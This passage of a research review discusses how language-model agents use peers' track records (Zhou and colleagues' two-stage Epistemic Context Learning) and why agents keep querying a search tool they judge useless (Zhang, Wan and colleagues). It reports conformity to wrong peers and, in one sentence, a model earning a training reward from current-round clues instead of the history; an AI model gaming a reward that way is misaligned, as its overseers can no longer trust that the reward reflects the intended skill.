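| Qwen, seeing only the answers | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, seeing the peers' reasoning too | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |

(In the third row, the model guesses between the peers if neither has its own answer.)

Qwen's results are closest to the third pattern. If it had relied mainly on the record, the swap would have greatly reduced its accuracy, but it lost only 11 points, or 5 when it could read the peers' reasoning. On programming questions with the reasoning visible, it did slightly better after the swap.

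Recognising a right answer whoever gives it is a strength, so the swap test alone does not show that Qwen was doing anything wrong. The all-wrong test reveals a problem, because accuracy with only the answers visible fell far below what a similar model achieved alone. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as conformity. The training probably contributed, since one of the two peers had always been right. A model could have learned to always pick one of their two answers without losing any accuracy during training.

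### Judging the record first

Epistemic Context Learning is Zhou and colleagues' method for making a model use the record. It has two stages:

1. The model sees only the history and writes a summary of how reliable each peer has been. It does not yet know the current question or anyone's answer to it.
2. The model sees its summary, the current question and the peers' answers, but no longer the history itself. It then gives its own answer.

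The separation prevents a peer's fluent answer to the current question from influencing how the model assesses that peer. It applies something like Christensen's Independence principle, because the model has to assess its peers before it sees whether they agree with it on the disputed question. Even without training, Qwen's accuracy on programming questions rose from 50.0% to 75.7% when it saw only the peers' answers.

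Zhou and colleagues then added a reward to the training. At the end of the first stage the model names the most trustworthy peer, and it earns 1 point if the name is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second stage still earns its reward for the right final answer. The table shows Qwen's accuracy after training:

| Questions and information | One stage | Two stages | Two stages, added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
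| Mathematics, answers only | 73.0% | 75.7% | 81.1% |
| Mathematics, with reasoning | 86.5% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Programming, answers only | 75.7% | 77.0% | 89.2% |
| Programming, with reasoning | 86.5% | 91.9% | 100% |

The reward helped only when combined with two-stage training. When the researchers added it to one-stage training, accuracy on answers-only mathematics fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. The model could earn the reward by looking for clues in the current round instead of studying the history. The reward also requires someone to know which peer is reliable, which was easy here because the researchers had chosen the reliable peer.

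### How large are the gains?

The main tests used four peers, five earlier rounds and difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. In the "natural" setting, Gemini 3 Flash was the strong peer and three much smaller models were the weak ones. In the "adversarial" setting, one model played all four peers, arguing for the right answer in one role and for wrong answers in the other three.

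The eight models tested all date from 2025: three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers trained only the two smallest. On MMLU-Pro in the adversarial setting, the two-stage method with a named peer beat the same model without a history in every case, by 3 to 13 percentage points. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 90.0% when it could see the peers' reasoning, compared with 81.1% for the 30-billion-parameter version without a history, but only the smaller model had been trained on this task.

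The gains were less consistent in the natural setting. When only the answers were visible, the change on MMLU-Pro ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11. The two Gemini models gained little overall. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because the strong peer was itself Gemini 3 Flash and knew much the same things. Identifying a reliable peer does not help an agent that already has the same answer.

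The test sets are small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so a single GPQA question changes the score by 2.5 points. If a model's true accuracy is 85%, its score on 40 questions will typically be off by almost 6 points by chance. Comparing two methods on the same questions removes some of this noise, but many of the smaller differences could still be due to chance.

Every group also contained a reliable peer. When the model has to name the most trustworthy peer, it cannot answer that none deserves trust. BaRe-Mem, by contrast, includes a rule for ignoring all the advisers.

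### Can the models tell who is reliable?

The histories contain questions and the peers' answers, but do not mark which answers were right. In one example, four players are asked when spring begins in the United States. Three choose dates in April or May, and the fourth chooses 21 March. A model can count this in the fourth player's favour only if it already knows the date; otherwise it learns nothing about any of the players. The model must therefore check the answers itself to turn a history into a track record.

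Zhou and colleagues examined five models, whose ability to identify the reliable peer depended on how hard the questions were. In the adversarial setting, all five identified the reliable peer in 82% to 100% of cases on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, which is harder, the three larger models did so in 85% to 92.5% of cases, but the two small Qwen3 models did so in only 40% to 52.5%. Guessing would give 25%.

The small models could probably have done better by simply counting how often each peer's past answers matched their own. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answers 55% of GPQA questions correctly on its own. If the three unreliable peers always gave three different wrong answers, and Qwen3's own mistakes were spread evenly among them, this count would have picked out the reliable peer about 75% of the time. The model's actual rate was 50% to 52.5%. Part of the difficulty may be that it had to work through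 five hard questions at once.

The task was also easier than most real ones, because in the adversarial setting the good peer was always right and the others were always wrong. If one peer is right 90% of the time and another 75% of the time, the better peer will have the higher score after five rounds only 58% of the time, even with verified outcomes. They will tie 29% of the time, and the worse peer will be ahead 13% of the time.

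Zhou and colleagues also report how accurate the final answers were when the model had named the right peer and when it had not. Converting their percentages into numbers of questions shows where the mistakes came from. These are the results for the 40 GPQA questions with only the answers visible. The reliable peer gave the right answer every time:

| Model | Named the reliable peer | Of these, wrong answers | Named another peer | Of these, wrong answers |
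|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 7 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 4 | 24 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Qwen3-8B made 16 of its 20 mistakes after identifying the wrong peer as reliable, so most of its errors began with a poor estimate of peer reliability. DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini usually identified the reliable peer. They made 10 of their 13 mistakes after doing so and then choosing an answer different from that peer's. This can be reasonable for a model that is usually right on its own, but a better estimate would have prevented few of their errors.

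### When a trusted peer turns wrong

A model that never rejected the trusted peer's answer would have the opposite problem. Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap and all-wrong tests with the larger models, none of which had been through their training. The table shows accuracy on GPQA with only the answers visible, and the two-stage rows use the version that names a peer:

| | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
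|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| With peers, no history | 77.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Two stages | 82.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| Two stages, swapped | 62.5% | 75.0% | 35.0% |
| No history, all wrong | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |
| Two stages, all wrong | 45.0% | 72.5% | 35.0% |
| Two stages plus own answer, all wrong | 65.0% | 80.0% | 55.0% |

The drop in accuracy after the swap shows that the model relies on the record, since it could not lose accuracy this way otherwise. Zhou and colleagues present this as proof that their method works, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the record to the right degree. Some loss is unavoidable, because any agent that learns to trust a good source will lose accuracy when that source first fails.

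Comparing each agent's odds of being right gives a rough idea of how much reliance was justified. With a flat prior, five right answers out of five give a peer an estimated reliability of 6/7, or odds of 6 to 1. DeepSeek's own accuracy of 77.5% corresponds to odds of about 3.4 to 1, so it should follow the peer when they disagree. Gemini's accuracy of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so it should usually keep its own answer, but its accuracy fell to 35%. Gemini gave the peer's short record far too much weight, unless its prior was that peers are either excellent or useless. Under that prior, five successes would be strong evidence of excellence and would justify more trust.

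The format of the summary may contribute. If the first stage outputs only a peer's name, the second stage can't distinguish a peer that was right five times out of five from one that was right only three times but still beat the others. A free-form summary can preserve these counts. On GPQA, with only the answers visible, all three models lost less after the swap when the summary was free-form. But on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek and Gemini lost more, so missing counts can't be the whole explanation.

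Giving the model its own independent answer as an extra input helped more consistently. In the all-wrong test, it raised accuracy by 20 points for DeepSeek and Gemini and by 7.5 for GPT-5-mini. Gemini still scored 35 points lower than when it answered alone. It often abandoned its own answer even though that answer was in its input, so it failed to weigh evidence it already had.

### Sources the agent already judges useless

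*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) reported an even clearer gap between judgement and action. The source in its experiment is a search tool instead of another agent, but the decision to stop relying on it is similar. Agents had up to eight actions to answer questions that required two facts. In some conditions the tool failed throughout and returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. In others it recovered after one to three failures, so it was wrong to give up at once.

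At each step, the researchers asked the agent whether the latest result was useful, using a copy of the conversation that the agent never saw again. They used another copy to ask how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued, and how likely if it answered now. Then they recorded what it did in the original conversation.

Every model whose judgements the researchers recorded recognised a failing tool's results as useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, reached this point on 284 questions. It got 114 of them right when the program forced it to answer, but it answered only one of those 114 when left to decide for itself.

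Zhang and colleagues found that expecting the next search to succeed, which might be a good reason to continue, did not explain why agents continued. By Llama 3.1-8B's own estimates, answering immediately was the better choice at 595 points, but the model did so at only 32 of them.

They also had to distinguish agents that stop because of the evidence from agents that stop because time is running out. They therefore compared decisions at the same step:

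Δ = chance of stopping after only useless results − chance of stopping when an earlier result was useful

In both cases the agent judged the latest result useless. An agent that responds to a growing run of failures has a positive Δ, while one that responds only to elapsed time has a Δ of zero. The four open models, released in 2024 and 2025, all had a negative Δ. This can be reasonable, since an agent with one useful result may have enough to answer. But a further analysis of the three smallest models found no sign that additional useless results made them more likely to stop.

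Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of telling the agents more:

- **Permission to answer from memory.** This hardly changed two of the small models. A third stopped earlier, but often before the tool had had a chance to recover.
- **A stated limit on actions.** The small models now answered, but mostly on the last action. When the limit doubled to 16, they waited until the sixteenth.
- **A running count of useless results.** The small models still did not base their stops on it.
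- **A written rule to stop after five useless results.** Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it partly, and the other two open models answered early whatever they had judged.
- **A second search tool that worked.** Two Qwen3 models switched at the first useless result when the main tool failed throughout. By the fourth action, Llama had switched on only 17% of questions.

The most reliable solution was to take the decision away from the model. After five useless judgements in a row, the surrounding program allowed the model to give only a final answer. Averaged over all the conditions, this raised the success rate of the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 3 to 10 percentage points. The threshold of five suits a tool that recovers after at most three failures, and an operator would need a different one for a source that recovers more slowly.

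Success rates alone would not have revealed the problem. Stating the limit on actions worked as well as the enforced rule for some models, and better for Qwen2.5-7B. Waiting until the deadline does no harm if searches are free, but it does when each query costs money or, as with A's drones, each act of reliance puts something at risk.

Sarker and colleagues' negotiating agents and the models in DelegationBench showed a similar gap between their judgements and their actions. Such agents need a rule that turns an estimate into an action, but the small Qwen3 models need verified outcomes because they failed to identify a reliable peer.

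Newer models may do better at both. Several models from 2025 and 2026 used a partner's record in Chen's escape game, and GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always chose well when Chu and Huang gave it the facts about each partner. Neither experiment tests how a model responds when a trusted peer is suddenly and persuasively wrong about a hard question.

Claude Sonnet 5, the only 2026 model in Zhang and colleagues' study, was also the only one whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence when no rule was enforced. Even so, it used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. With a tool that failed throughout, the rule raised its success rate from 40% to 51%. Across all six conditions, the gain was only about two percentage points, which could be chance with 100 questions.
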